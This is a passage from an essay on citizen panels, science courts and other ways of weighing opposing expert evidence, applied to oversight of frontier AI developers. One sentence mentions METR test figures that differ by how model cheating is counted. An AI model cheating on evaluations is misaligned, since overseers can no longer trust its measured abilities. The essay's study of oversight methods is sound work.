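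Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues (2013), in *Evaluation Report on the 2012 Citizens' Initiative Reviews*, tested whether the panel's statement on Measure 85 taught voters anything. They recruited about 400 Oregon voters online who had neither voted nor read the pamphlet, and randomly assigned them to four groups of roughly equal size. One group read the panel's statement, another read two pages of paid arguments from the campaigns, a third read the state's official explanation and financial estimate, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then judged whether ten claims about the measure were true or false, or answered "don't know".

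On average, readers of the panel's statement answered twice as many questions correctly as the control group, and they did better on nine of the ten questions. They also did significantly better than readers of the campaign arguments, who did better than readers of the official text. When the researchers gave extra credit for confident correct answers and deducted points for wrong ones, readers of the panel's statement scored more than twice as high as any other group.

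This is good evidence that a page written by citizens can inform other citizens, but weaker evidence for having experts oppose each other. The experiment compared documents, and no panel studied Measure 85 without advocates, so nobody knows how much the advocates contributed to the page. Fewer than 2 per cent of the voters the researchers emailed completed the survey. At least one of the ten items, on whether the measure would stop the legislature from diverting school funds, closely matched the panel's first key finding, which gave readers of the page an advantage.

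Later experiments found that reading any of the five statements written in 2014 increased knowledge. Across the five, the gain was larger than the difference in knowledge between people with a college degree and people with only a high school education. In Colorado, though, reading the state's own voting guide produced about the same gain.

The effects on votes were less consistent. In Jackson County, Oregon, 75 per cent of those who read the statement supported a ban on genetically modified crops, compared with 63 per cent of the control group. Support for a proposal to change Oregon's primary elections was 44 per cent among readers and 56 per cent in the control group. The Oregon statement on food labelling had no net effect on voting. Printing the panel's own vote made no significant difference in the two Oregon experiments that tested it, which suggests that readers were not simply copying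 the panel.

The panels and the electorate agreed on six of the nine measures:

| Measure | Panel: for–against | Election result |
|---|---|---|
| Longer minimum sentences, Oregon 2010 | 3–21 | 57% for |
| Medical marijuana supply, Oregon 2010 | 13–11 | 56% against |
| Corporate tax refunds to schools, Oregon 2012 | 19–5 | 60% for |
| Private casinos, Oregon 2012 | 7–17 | 71% against |
| Ban on genetically modified crops, Jackson County 2014 | 14–6 | 66% for |
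| Open primaries, Oregon 2014 | 5–14 | 68% against |
| Labels on genetically modified food, Oregon 2014 | 9–11 | 51% against |
| Labels on genetically modified food, Colorado 2014 | 11–9 | 66% against |
| Pension reform, Phoenix 2014 | 8–11 | 57% against |

Whether a panel agrees with the electorate doesn't show whether it is right. We can learn more by comparing the two panels on food labelling. Some of the same advocates appeared at both and changed their presentations little, yet one panel narrowly opposed labelling and the other narrowly supported it. Chance alone could easily produce this difference. If a population is evenly split, the number of supporters in a random group of 20 will typically differ from ten by about two. When a panel's vote is close, its reasons are therefore more useful to other voters than the result.

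### What has become of the review

In 2016 a review panel endorsed a $3 billion tax increase by 11 votes to 9, according to Willamette Week's *Independent Citizen Panel Endorses Proposed $3 Billion Tax Increase* (2016), but voters rejected it that November. The state held no review in 2018 or 2020 because the commission in charge lacked the money. The Oregon Legislative Policy and Research Office's *Direct Democracy in Oregon* (2020) explains that the commission depended entirely on foundations and individual donors, and could not accept money from political committees, companies or unions. Those rules protect the panels from the groups with the most at stake, but they also exclude many of the donors best able to pay. The legislature never provided public funds to make up for this, and well-funded interest groups were unenthusiastic about a programme that made their advertising less effective.

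The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 755* (2019) proposed an endowment for the commission. A 2023 bill to abolish it was still in committee when the legislature adjourned (Open States, 2023). The commission still exists in law and must check before each general election whether it can afford to run a review. In 2026 it had no initiatives to choose from, because none qualified for the ballot. This had not happened since 1966, according to Nesbitt's *Are we letting Oregon's initiative process become a playground for political weirdness?* (2026). Organisers have also run pilot reviews in Arizona, Massachusetts, California and Finland.

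### Wind farms in Scotland

Citizens' juries in Scotland found opposing experts harder to handle. In 2013 and 2014, 47 jurors in three towns considered what policy should govern wind farms. Each jury met on two Saturdays and heard two witnesses in favour of wind farms, two against and one neutral. Each witness spoke for 10 to 15 minutes, took questions for 20, and later answered any remaining questions in writing. The advocates were there to persuade the jurors, but the format did not have them question each other.

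Roberts and Lightbody, who had worked on the project, found that jurors worried about what the "facts" and the "truth" were when the evidence was contradictory. The jurors responded strongly to anecdotes and emotional stories. Their own discussions tended to focus on factual points, but a witness's affiliation and manner still affected how true the claims seemed. Some witnesses used dense charts and technical language, and some did not give proper sources, though each believed their own evidence was unbiased and well referenced. An opposing expert with the right to ask for a source might have exposed these problems sooner than a juror new to the subject.

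Roberts and Lightbody recommend including witnesses who know the subject but have not taken a side, because they can help jurors see how evidence relates to values and priorities. Such a witness could point out, for example, that both sides accept the same estimate of a wind farm's output but disagree about what a view of the hills is worth. This is plausible, and a neutral witness in another of the projects helped citizens digest what the advocates had told them. But all three Scottish juries heard a neutral witness, so the project can't show how they would have managed without one.

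The witnesses were less satisfied than the jurors. Few said they would take part in a similar project again, and few thought well of the citizens' abilities. They had prepared, travelled and answered follow-up questions without pay for a research exercise that decided nothing.

### Two reactors in South Korea

South Korea gave a much larger panel a real decision. In 2017 the government of President Moon Jae-in, who had promised to move the country away from nuclear power, suspended work on two partly built reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, and then asked a citizen panel whether to finish them. The 471 people who completed the process studied the question for about a month, ending with a three-day residential session. The camps for and against construction each wrote part of the briefing book, presented their cases and answered the panel's questions.

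In the opening survey, 36.6 per cent wanted to resume construction, 27.6 per cent wanted to stop it and 35.8 per cent were undecided. In the final vote, 59.5 per cent chose to resume and 40.5 per cent to stop. As the undecided made up their minds, support for resuming rose by 22.9 percentage points and support for stopping by 12.9. The government accepted the result and work restarted.

The panel adopted only part of the winning camp's programme. It backed finishing two reactors that had already cost a great deal of money, but a majority, 53.2 per cent, also said that South Korea should reduce its use of nuclear power. The country could do both by building fewer reactors in future. The vote to finish the reactors counts against the fear that a citizen panel will endorse whatever the government that convened it wants. It doesn't show that the advocates caused the shift, because no comparable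 panel studied the same question without them.

### The organisers' power over expertise

A citizen panel may be free to reach any conclusion and still depend on the people who choose its experts. In most of the projects that Roberts and Lightbody reviewed, an oversight panel decided which themes or points of view the citizens should hear about, and in several it also suggested the witnesses. They argue that citizens should ideally decide what they need to know and who should tell them, but organisers generally lacked the time and money for this. Citizens chose at least some of the witnesses in only three of the ten projects.

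Even then, the jurors usually chose from somebody else's list. The first Adelaide jury could pick its experts only from 85 people who had made submissions to an official inquiry. A second, larger jury could add names, and its list of 200 candidates included 160 suggested by a group of interested parties and 40 by the jurors. This made the jury more independent, but people who are new to a subject may not know which kind of expert they are missing.

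Using opposing advocates reduces the organisers' power but doesn't remove it. At the Jackson County review, the supporters of the ban on genetically modified crops came from the official campaign, but the organisers found the opponents. Picking a weak opponent can tilt a hearing as much as picking a friendly "neutral" expert, and the panel may find it harder to notice because the hearing still looks like a fair contest. The campaigns can also gain too much control. In 2014 the Oregon panellists began with a list of claims that the advocates had mostly written, and spent much of their time ranking and editing it. A point that neither campaign wanted to raise was less likely to reach the final page.

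Letting each side choose its own experts works best where the sides already exist. A ballot measure has sponsors and usually an organised opposition. A company's plan to release an AI model also has an obvious sponsor, but somebody would have to appoint and fund the opposition.

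## The case against adversarial hearings, and what critics would use instead

Someone would also have to decide which questions the developer and its opponents would argue, and critics of the science court thought this choice alone could bias the outcome. They published most of their objections between 1976 and 1981, after the presidential task force published its plan. Robert Banks, who reviewed the debate in 1980, called the plan "profoundly naive, internally inconsistent, and inherently unworkable". Jurs collects these objections, most of which also apply to hearings before citizens, though not always with the same force.

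### Choosing the facts is already political

The physicist Earl Callen wrote to *Science* in September 1976 that nobody could easily separate the facts from the rest of a dispute. Soon afterwards, in the same journal, the physicist Barry Casper argued that somebody must choose the significant questions before any judge can weigh the facts, and that this choice generally depends on political judgements and values. For example, a science court asked only whether saccharin causes cancer would not report on whether the sweetener helps diabetics avoid sugar, which is also a factual question and might matter as much to the decision. Even if every finding were correct, the court's report would make a ban look more attractive than a fuller report would.

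Casper thought the separation was undesirable even where possible, because facts about a technology become important only in light of other considerations. He wanted to involve the public earlier and objected to the assumption that existing decision makers needed scientist judges to weigh the facts for them. David Bazelon, a federal appeals judge, similarly wrote in *Technology and the Legal Process* (1977) that many supposedly technical decisions "involve painful value choices".

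The task force's procedure partly addresses this objection. The two sides would write the factual claims themselves, so a saccharin manufacturer could try to include a claim about the benefit to diabetics. But a group without an advocate could not add any claims, and the referee might rule a claim irrelevant to the organisers' question.

A more recent reply gives up the separation. In Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), the political theorist describes a court that would debate a policy, such as whether Covid-19 lockdowns should be strict or looser. Scientists on each side would question each other to expose the uncertainty in their views. Randomly selected citizens, bringing their own political beliefs, would then choose between the two policies. Issues in Science and Technology's *Judging the Science* says the idea raises difficult questions but is valuable,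 at least as a thought experiment, because it would let citizens contest decisions now made without them.

Pamuk's version addresses Casper's complaint about isolated facts but not his complaint about who sets the question. Citizens who must choose between two lockdown policies can't propose a third. A panel on frontier AI would face this problem early, because a developer's risk report already divides the subject into the dangers the company has decided to track.

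### A fair hearing need not be an accurate one

Abraham Sofaer, a law professor, wrote in 1978 that adversarial procedure was "peculiarly ill-suited" to finding the truth. Its rules protect due process and neutrality and give each side its turn, but they can't ensure that the better-supported claim wins. Albert Matheny and Bruce Williams argued in 1981 that the science court's supporters had confused a fair hearing with an accurate one, and feared that the court's findings would acquire a "false validity" and discourage further inquiry. Other critics added that advocates care more about winning than about the truth, and that the hearings would be extremely expensive.

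Part of the problem is how each side picks its experts before the hearing. Bernard Goldstein, who directed an environmental health institute in New Jersey, told a scientific meeting that opinion on most scientific questions forms a bell-shaped curve, with most scientists near the middle. A lawyer looks for a witness at one end, expecting the opposing lawyer to look at the other, according to *Judges Urged to Appoint Their Own Expert Witnesses* in Oncology NEWS International. The people who decide may therefore never hear the view that most of the field holds.

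An English murder trial shows how badly adversarial hearings can fail. *Redesigning the Science Court* (Sevier, 2014) recounts the case of Sally Clark, who was accused of killing her two baby sons. The paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury that the odds of two cot deaths in a household like hers were 1 in 73 million. He had squared the odds of a single death, 1 in 8,543, which is valid only if the two deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Clark's lawyers had the right to cross-examine him, yet the jury convicted her, and she spent more than three years in prison before an appeal court overturned the verdict.

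A trained statistician would recognise Meadow's mistake at once, so the case is stronger evidence against opposing experts before a lay jury than against Kantrowitz's bench of scientists. Supporters of adversarial procedure can also point out that advocates who want to win have a reason to check the evidence. Sevier mentions an older argument that biased advocates may examine evidence more thoroughly than an unbiased investigator, which would make the result more accurate, at least sometimes.

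Kantrowitz offered two examples of success. The first concerned routine breast X-rays for women under 50. He said that the threat of a science court brought the parties together to discuss the merits, and that professional societies then changed their official recommendation. In the second, he said, a federal energy agency used the procedure to evaluate competing designs for fusion reactors. Both accounts come from the plan's chief promoter. The first case involved no hearing, so it suggests only that the prospect of public questioning can get experts to talk.

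### No judge is both competent and uncommitted

Dorothy Nelkin, a sociologist of science, doubted that anyone could find judges without a predisposition and thought the task force's method of choosing advocates untenable. Richard Talbott saw a contradiction in the selection rules. They would exclude anyone with "rather clear and firmly held views" on the technical dispute, but anyone able to understand it would probably have formed such views already.

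The task force's answer was to take judges from adjacent fields, giving up some competence for neutrality. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the dispute. A social scientist who had never trained an AI model could have noticed that, in Anthropic's survey of 16 employees, an answer defined as "below 50 per cent" does not establish a low risk. But the same person would struggle to tell whether a model had failed a hard programming task because it lacked the ability or because the testers had given it poor tools.

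Talbott's objection is especially strong for frontier AI, where many of the people who understand the tests work for a developer, used to work for one or depend on one for access. A citizen panel partly avoids it, because the panellists don't need to be experts, so organisers can easily find people with no stake in the companies. But the organisers still have to find a referee and advocates who understand the subject, and the citizens lack the training that was the reason for using scientists as judges.

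### A verdict may carry too much authority

Critics worried that people would rely too heavily on the findings Kantrowitz wanted the science court to produce for policy makers. The biologist Barry Commoner called the plan "a very serious attempt to reintroduce authoritarianism in science". At the Leesburg meeting, critics asked whether a little-known scientist could challenge a supreme court of science. Nelkin expected readers to treat the findings as definitive and drop the qualifications. Others feared that researchers who held a minority view would find it harder to get funding once the court had ruled against them. That could have happened even though the court had no power to punish anyone, which made the comparisons with Galileo's trial and Orwell's *1984* overblown.

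Supporters replied that the findings would be provisional and would admit what remained unknown. That was a fair answer about the report's contents, but Nelkin was concerned about how people would use it. American courts provide some evidence on this. Joe Cecil of the Federal Judicial Center, which does research for the federal courts, studied 58 cases with court-appointed experts, and in 56 of them the ruling broadly followed the experts' findings. The experts may simply have been right, so the figure doesn't prove that judges deferred too readily. It does suggest that a neutral scientific finding usually decides the matter once a court has asked for one.

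If a citizen panel's statement includes the vote, readers can see how uncertain its conclusion is. Few would mistake a food-labelling panel's 11–9 vote for settled science. But a company could still advertise a narrow vote in its favour as public approval, and an opponent could present a narrow vote against it as public rejection.

### Two equal sides can misrepresent a lopsided field

A hearing with one advocate on each side gives each view half the time, whether scientists are evenly split or nearly all agree. This makes the format useful to anyone who would benefit from keeping a settled question open.

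*Tales from a Troubled Marriage*, Houck's essay on science in environmental law, begins with a passage from a memorandum that the pollster Frank Luntz wrote for Republican politicians in the early 2000s. Luntz observed that voters believed scientists had reached no consensus on global warming, and warned that voters would change their views if they came to think the science was settled. He therefore advised politicians to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate. By then the United Nations' climate panel had already concluded, in 2001, that greenhouse gases had probably caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

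Luntz needed voters to keep hearing two sides. That didn't require showing that the planet wasn't warming, or even finding a majority of scientists who doubted it. A public hearing with equal time would have served his purpose well, even if the dissenting expert had performed badly.

Defenders reply that a properly run hearing makes vague doubt hard to maintain. If an advocate said only that the science was uncertain, the referee would ask for specific claims, such as that changes in the sun explain the recent warming, and the other side could test each one. Under the task force's plan, the scientists acting as judges would also have ruled on each disputed claim, and could have found that one side was wrong. Hearings before citizens still test specific claims but lack those rulings, so this objection grows stronger when lay people replace the scientists. Organisers could tell the panel roughly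 how many specialists hold each view. That would correct the impression of an even split, but it would also encourage panellists to count experts instead of weighing reasons, and a majority of specialists has sometimes been wrong.

Expert opinion on frontier AI is seldom as lopsided as it is on climate change, because researchers disagree sharply about the gravest risks and have little direct evidence. Who benefits from doubt matters more. If a model may be sold unless someone proves it dangerous, doubt helps the developer, as it helped opponents of climate policy. But when the developer must first show that the model is safe, as in a safety case, doubt helps the challenger, who could exaggerate it just as deliberately.

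### Mediation between the experts

Most of these critics still wanted lay people to learn why experts disagree. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1977, Nancy Abrams and Stephen Berry proposed mediation as a better alternative to science courts. In scientific mediation, a neutral person works with experts from opposing sides until they have written a single document that explains where they agree, where they disagree and why. The explanation is the most valuable part because an official needs to know whether two experts are using different data or have the same data and differ about how cautious to be. In *Recasting Science*, Connie Ozawa makes the broader case for co-operative methods, arguing that conventional procedures put science in a "conquer or perish" role.

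Mediation would suit METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol. A mediator could get opposing advocates to sign a two-sentence statement that the figures of 11 hours and more than 270 hours come from the same tests and differ only in how cheating is counted. Cross-examination might take an hour to establish this for the panel.

Mediation would therefore make a panel less dependent on the developer to explain the evidence. A joint document might also name tests nobody had run or results the company had not released, but the mediator could not run the tests or obtain the results. Field's objection to Mazur's version applies too, since a company that expects approval anyway has little reason to bargain.

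### The Danish consensus conference

The Danish Board of Technology, which Denmark's parliament set up, began holding consensus conferences in 1987. The Wilson Center's *Reinventing Technology Assessment* treats them as a European method of participatory technology assessment, in which ordinary people help assess a technology. A panel of about 15 citizens usually spends two weekends learning about the subject and then writes questions for experts. It also helps choose the experts. At a public conference lasting several days, the experts answer these questions and any follow-ups, and the panel writes a report. Experts may correct factual errors in the report but not change its conclusions.

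A citizen panel answers Casper's criticism better than a science court could, because the people who must live with the technology choose the questions. A panel on an AI model might ask who will be liable for mistakes, or what happens to people who come to rely on the model, even if the developer's risk report covers neither. The method also doesn't need two equal sides, so if nine of ten invited experts agree, the panel will see that.

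A consensus conference would mainly help citizens interpret the developer's evidence. It would also slightly weaken the developer's power to choose what to report, since a panel could publicly ask for a missing result and describe any refusal in its own report. But the developer could still refuse, and nobody would have the job of working out which result was missing. Because the panel seeks consensus, a point that one panellist finds decisive and the others find obscure may also drop out of the final text.

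### Court-appointed experts, and whether the public would accept them

American judges have long wanted scientific help that does not come from the parties. *Expertise on Trial* (2018) quotes Judge Learned Hand's complaint, in a 1911 patent case about adrenaline, that courts "blunder along" without "unpartisan and authoritative scientific assistance". Federal rules now allow a judge to appoint an independent expert who studies the evidence, reports to the court and may testify. In the 1990s a federal judge handling thousands of claims about silicone breast implants appointed a panel of four scientists from different fields. They reported in 1998 that the evidence did not show that implants caused diseases of the immune system.

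Courts rarely appoint their own experts. When the Federal Judicial Center began to study the practice in 1990, Cecil found more articles calling for court-appointed experts than cases that had used one. According to Oncology NEWS International, the Supreme Court justice Stephen Breyer attributed judges' reluctance to unfamiliarity and to worries about taking control from the lawyers or intruding on the jury's work. He also asked where a court could find "a truly neutral expert", the same objection Nelkin raised. *Overcoming Judicial Innumeracy* (2025) explores a more modest arrangement, in which courts would commission formal peer review of the parties' expert reports. The reviewers would independently assess each side's work without taking over the case.

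Sevier tested how ordinary people regard these arrangements by asking Americans recruited online to imagine themselves as possible litigants. They read about a woman who blamed a company's blood-pressure drug for severe stomach bleeding. In one version, each side hired its own expert and could cross-examine the other's. In another, the court appointed the expert and nobody could cross-examine. Participants rated the procedure from 1 to 7 for accuracy and for legitimacy, which included how much voice, control and respect it gave the parties. Among 241 participants, the procedure with a court-appointed expert scored higher for accuracy (5.14 to 4.40), while the one with opposing experts scored higher for legitimacy (4.70 to 4.30).

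Sevier then tried to combine the advantages. He gave 280 people one of four procedures each, including a court-appointed expert whom both sides could cross-examine:

| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court's expert, with cross-examination | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Court's expert, without cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| Parties choose experts from a court's pool, with cross-examination | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
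| Parties choose any experts, with cross-examination | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |

The combination ranked first on every measure. Sevier calls it a redesigned science court and argues that the earlier proposals failed partly because they neglected legitimacy. The experiment can't establish that, since none of the four procedures used scientists as judges. It also measured how accurate people expected a procedure to be, not how often it was right. The scores for the second and fourth rows match those from Sevier's first experiment almost exactly, so the two experiments may not independently confirm each other.

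The study supports a narrower conclusion, that people seem to want a neutral expert whom somebody can challenge. Among procedures with a court's expert, legitimacy was 1.42 points lower when nobody could cross-examine the expert. A citizen panel might therefore do well to appoint its own adviser and let the developer and its critics question the adviser in front of the panel.

The adviser would make the panel less dependent on the company's explanations. The panel's access to the evidence needed to check them would depend on the powers of whoever appointed the adviser. A court can order a party to hand over documents, but an adviser to a voluntary panel might have only the published system card.

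### Experts who give evidence together

Australian judges have tried to make the parties' experts act less like partisans without replacing them. Edmond (2009) describes "concurrent evidence", which lawyers call "hot-tubbing", in which the experts testify together. Typically they meet beforehand without the lawyers and write a joint report on what they agree and disagree about. In court, the judge takes them through the disputed points one at a time. The experts can comment on each other's answers and question each other directly, and the lawyers can still ask questions.

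Joint sessions make opposing experts easier to compare because their answers come a minute apart. In an ordinary trial, a jury may hear one expert on Tuesday and the opposing expert a week later, and must remember what the first one said about the same blood test. Experts are also likely to be more careful about overstating a claim when a colleague who knows the literature is sitting beside them. Gertner and Sanders (2018), in *Alternatives to Traditional Adversary Methods of Presenting Scientific Expertise*, favour relatively minor changes to trials because adversarial proceedings often leave the parties feeling fairly treated but have a weaker reputation for accuracy. Small changes might improve accuracy while preserving most of that sense of fairness.

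Edmond is more sceptical, and suggests the Australian reforms may have been weaker because they relied on conventional ideas such as the "ethos of science", the belief that scientists share norms that make them disinterested. An expert whom a company has paid for twenty years does not become disinterested by giving evidence alongside an opponent. A confident speaker may also dominate a joint conversation more easily than a formal examination, where each witness has a turn.

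A panel on frontier AI could easily use a joint session. Like mediation, it would help with explanation, and the citizens could also watch and interrupt. It would not change testing, reporting or access. If the company's expert had seen the full test results and the other expert had seen only the published summary, they would have a friendly conversation but still be unequally informed.

### Inspectors who stay on the site

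All of these methods begin once the evidence exists, whereas standing inspection begins earlier. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, gives its inspectors offices at every operating nuclear power station in the country, and operators must give them prompt access to the plant. The inspectors watch maintenance and talk to staff over months, so they can see how the station runs on days when nobody has prepared for a visit.

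A regulator's inspector with an office at an AI company could see which evaluations the staff had run, including any that never reached a system card. An inspector who could read the original replies to Anthropic's employee survey would have had a good chance of noticing the unanswered follow-up question before the company published its report. With the model and enough computing time, the inspector could also repeat the company's tests and run new ones. Inspection could do more than any form of hearing to reduce the company's control over who runs the tests, what the public hears about and who can check it.

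An inspector's report would do less to explain the evidence, because inspectors normally write for a regulator rather than a panel of citizens. Inspectors can also grow close to the people they see every day, which is why the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long they stay at one plant. They may also share the company's view of which risks should be tested. Citizens who received such a report would have evidence from someone with access, but they would still need someone with a reason to ask about what the inspector had not looked for.

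## Can facts be separated from policy, and will both sides take part?

Kantrowitz and Mazur never got their federal experiment, but a few smaller attempts in the 1970s and 1980s provide evidence on two doubts about the science court. Casper and others doubted that anyone could separate the facts of a controversy from its politics. Field doubted that the stronger side would bargain if it had nothing to lose. The attempts did better at separating facts from politics than at getting the stronger side to bargain.

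### Three claims that nobody could refute

In the mid-1970s, citizens' groups in upstate New York opposed plans for very high-voltage transmission lines. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker, who worked at the Veterans Administration Hospital in Syracuse, argued at state permit hearings that the electromagnetic fields around the lines might harm people. Other experts argued that the fields were not hazardous. Mazur, who also worked in Syracuse, as a teacher, offered to referee the dispute. The task force's procedure required a referee to get hostile experts to state their claims in testable form, and nobody knew whether a referee with no power over the experts could do that.

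Mazur described the result in a chapter written with Marino and Becker, in *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*. He had written to the two of them and to four experts on the other side, introducing himself as nonpartisan and asking for help with a list of disputed facts. Only Marino and Becker produced a list. It made three claims:

1. Fields of this kind can cause biological effects in people exposed to them.
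2. The fields around high-voltage lines are likely to cause such effects.
3. Nobody can show that any of these likely effects is harmless.

Most of the experts on the other side replied that the claims were vague and untestable, and they were right. To refute the first claim, they would have had to prove that the fields cannot cause any biological effect, and there is no end to the things one can measure in a human body. The second claim set no threshold for "likely", so no result could clearly contradict it. To refute the third, they would also have had to prove a negative, that no hazard exists.

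Mazur illustrated the problem with apple juice. If somebody claimed that drinking five gallons of it a year is harmful, the judges of a science court could not reject the claim without evidence on every possible disease. They could only report that nobody had found any harm, and some readers would conclude that apple juice was suspect.

A claim can also look precise and still be almost impossible to refute. One opponent of supersonic airliners wanted a science court to consider whether their exhaust would reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent". Any reduction above zero would have proved the opponent right.

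Mazur did not think that experts usually did this on purpose. An expert with few resources who is fighting a powerful industry tends to become defensive and make claims that the other side can't easily refute. Both sides can do it. A critic of an AI company might say that no test can prove a model safe, and the company might say that it has found no evidence of danger. Both statements could be true of a harmless or a dangerous model, so neither would help a panel decide.

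### The revised list

The exchange of letters cleared up one misunderstanding almost at once. Marino and Becker had opened by claiming that effects were possible, because they believed one of their opponents thought them impossible. The opponent told Mazur this was not so. The two sides had been in dispute for three years and had testified at the same hearings without communicating directly about what they disagreed on.

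Marino and Becker then rewrote their list. They now claimed that people exposed for as little as five years to the field of a 765-kilovolt line, of the design in a named permit application, would be more likely to differ from similar unexposed people in growth, biological stress, nervous system and heart function, or behaviour. For each of these four kinds of difference, they gave examples of what to measure, such as height, blood pressure or reaction time. Researchers could refute such a claim by comparing the two groups and finding no more difference than chance would produce.

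Two of the four opposing experts found the new version specific enough to disagree with. A third wrote that it was still "almost impossible to judge" from current knowledge or any reasonable experiment, and wanted Marino and Becker to specify the field strength and exposure period and to list every measure instead of giving examples. Otherwise, if a study found no difference in height or weight, Marino and Becker could propose measuring something else. The fourth did not comment. Mazur ended the exchange there because he thought it had already shown that a referee could isolate the factual issues.

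This is encouraging, but it is one exchange by post among six experts, and Mazur had a stake in the outcome. He had helped draft the task force's proposal, and he published his account with the two experts from one side of the dispute. He says he acted independently of them during the exchange and that the three decided to write together only afterwards. The chapter reports their opponents' objections in some detail, including the unflattering ones. Still, nobody from the other side signed the conclusion that the attempt had largely succeeded.

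The new list was also easier to test partly because it no longer mentioned hazard. Most of its items describe differences rather than injuries. A slightly slower reaction time might be trivial or an early sign of damage, and a family living beside the line would mainly want to know which.

Statistical choices matter too. The revised list gives about 18 measures. If the fields had no effect and the measures were independent, a study that tested each measure separately at the usual 5 per cent level would still have about a 60 per cent chance of finding at least one difference by luck. Someone has to decide how many differences, and how large, would count as confirming the claim, and a cautious health official would probably decide differently from a power company.

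Mazur answered this kind of objection by arguing that a referee needed to remove only blatant policy views from the factual claims. Values that both sides share, or that are too subtle to affect the decision, could stay. By 1993 he called the philosophical objection a "red herring", because none of the trials had run into serious trouble over it. He was right that his experts could argue about blood pressure without arguing about whether to build the line. But the threshold for a positive result is not always too subtle to matter, since it may determine what the judges report.

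In *The Separation of Facts and Values*, Kantrowitz (1995) made the more modest claim that "you can better separate facts and values if you try". He accepted that deciding to try is itself a value judgement. One of the article's main examples of scientists mixing facts with values is their warnings about global warming, which shows how hard it is to find somebody neutral to separate the two.

### Why the other experts would not debate

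Once Mazur had a usable list, the next step would have been a debate, but the experts who thought the lines safe refused to take part.

Some of them objected on principle. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and another dismissed Marino's arguments as "sophistic". Others thought a public hearing would do their side more harm than good, because it would give Marino's arguments undeserved credibility or because an untried procedure might "go wrong". One pointed out that a science court might contradict established bodies such as the National Academy of Sciences, with serious consequences for the country's electricity supply.

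That last worry was reasonable. If a careful review has already found no hazard, a contrary finding from an untested panel could alarm people for nothing. But an expert with weak evidence would have had the same reason to stay away, and an outsider could not tell from the refusal alone whether the expert's evidence was weak.

These experts had been willing to criticise the list by letter, which took little effort and gave Marino and Becker no publicity. A public debate, however, would have presented the two sides as equals. A developer might likewise answer a panel's written questions but decline to send anyone to debate an opponent.

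### The power line in Minnesota

A Minnesota governor tried to use a science court in a dispute that had already turned angry. Two electricity co-operatives were building a power line from a generating plant in North Dakota to the outskirts of Minneapolis. Federal agencies would not let it follow the interstate highways because they thought it would be unsightly, and state agencies kept it out of wildlife areas. So the co-operatives routed it across farmland, often diagonally. The Minnesota part needed 659 towers on the property of 476 landowners.

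Rudy Perpich became governor in December 1976. His staff concluded from legislative hearings that people were arguing about three things: how much the farmers should be paid, whether the co-operatives had followed the law, and whether the line was a danger to health. The staff thought the courts should deal with the first question and the legislature with the second. In March 1977, Perpich publicly proposed a science court for the third, and officials at the Ford Foundation and the National Science Foundation said they were willing to fund it.

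The two sides never agreed on what the court would do. According to *US and Japan discuss joint fusion projects*, a Physics Today article that also covers the science court, the co-operatives and Perpich wanted it to consider only health and safety. The farmers wanted it to consider whether the state needed the line, where else the line could go, how it would affect farming, and the use of eminent domain, the legal power to take private land for a public purpose. They also wanted the governor to be the judge instead of a panel of scientists. Perpich rejected both demands in the spring of 1978, and no court ever met.

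Alice Tripp, a farmer whose land the line crossed, emphasises a different obstacle. In *Farmers Topple Towers* (Tripp, 1980), she says that the farmers were told to stop protesting while the court sat, although construction would continue and the court would have no legal power. The line would have been up before the scientists reported. The farmers agreed to take part if construction stopped in the meantime, but the co-operatives refused. Tripp was a leading protester and had been arrested, so this is one side's version, but the chronology in *Minnesota Powerline Construction Oral History Project* (Schrom and Nelson, 1981) supports part of it. On 15 December 1977 the line's opponents agreed to demand a science court, and five days later they decided to support one only if construction halted.

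The dates also suggest that each side's interest in a hearing depended on its other options. A mediator from the American Arbitration Association met both sides on 16 March 1977 without success. Six days later a three-judge panel ordered a halt to all surveying and construction in Minnesota. With work already halted, a science court that spring would probably have caused no delay, but the opponents then had a good chance of stopping the line altogether in the ordinary courts. The judges ruled for the co-operatives in July, the state's supreme court did the same in September, and construction began on 1 November. Six weeks later, with few other options left, the opponents voted to demand a science court. By then a pause would have been expensive for the co-operatives, whose project eventually cost more than twice the original estimate of $537 million.

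In January 1978 Perpich authorised sending up to 175 state troopers to one of the counties on the route. The co-operatives finished the line, and by late 1980 its opponents had toppled 13 towers.

### What the farmers were arguing about

Barry Casper, the physicist who had criticised the science court in *Science*, and Paul Wellstone, a political scientist at the same Minnesota college, interviewed farmers who had joined the protest. They concluded that health had never been the farmers' main concern. The farmers objected to losing land without their consent for a social need they did not believe in. Casper and Wellstone thought health became prominent partly because official procedures such as environmental impact statements covered it, and partly because an uncertain danger helps to organise a protest. To the farmers, the proposed court was a forum for "quite peripheral technical issues".

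Ronnie Brooks, one of Perpich's assistants, disagreed and told Physics Today that health and safety were by far the main issues people had raised. Both accounts may be accurate. If a hearing can act on evidence of illness but not on a complaint about consent, a farmer who wants to stop the line will talk about illness. Casper also took sides, running with Tripp against Perpich's ticket in the 1978 primary and winning 20 per cent of the vote.

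Casper and Wellstone wanted a much broader adversarial forum. Kantrowitz replied that such a forum could exist alongside a science court, as long as the court dealt only with the scientific facts behind each issue and avoided values and "competing life styles".

This answer was better than it may sound, because some of the questions Perpich excluded were largely factual. Whether Minnesota needed the line depended partly on how much electricity people would use in the 1980s. Power companies were planning for growth, but by the time the line was finished, nationwide demand had levelled out, according to Minnesota Public Radio's *Powerline Blues*. This particular line may still have been needed, but an expert chosen by the farmers could have challenged the forecast without discussing lifestyles. Separating facts from values therefore did not require the narrow scope that Perpich chose.

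The farmers had another reason to distrust experts' hearings. At the earlier hearings on the line, the co-operatives' lawyers had asked farmers about their education and then repeatedly asked what made them experts. Philip Martin, who managed one of the co-operatives, later regretted this and recalled that a farmer would leave the stand "a really beaten individual". He said the company felt it had to challenge the farmers' testimony because judges would later read the transcripts. A referee who allowed questions only about the evidence could have stopped this, but people who had been through it had little reason to expect one.

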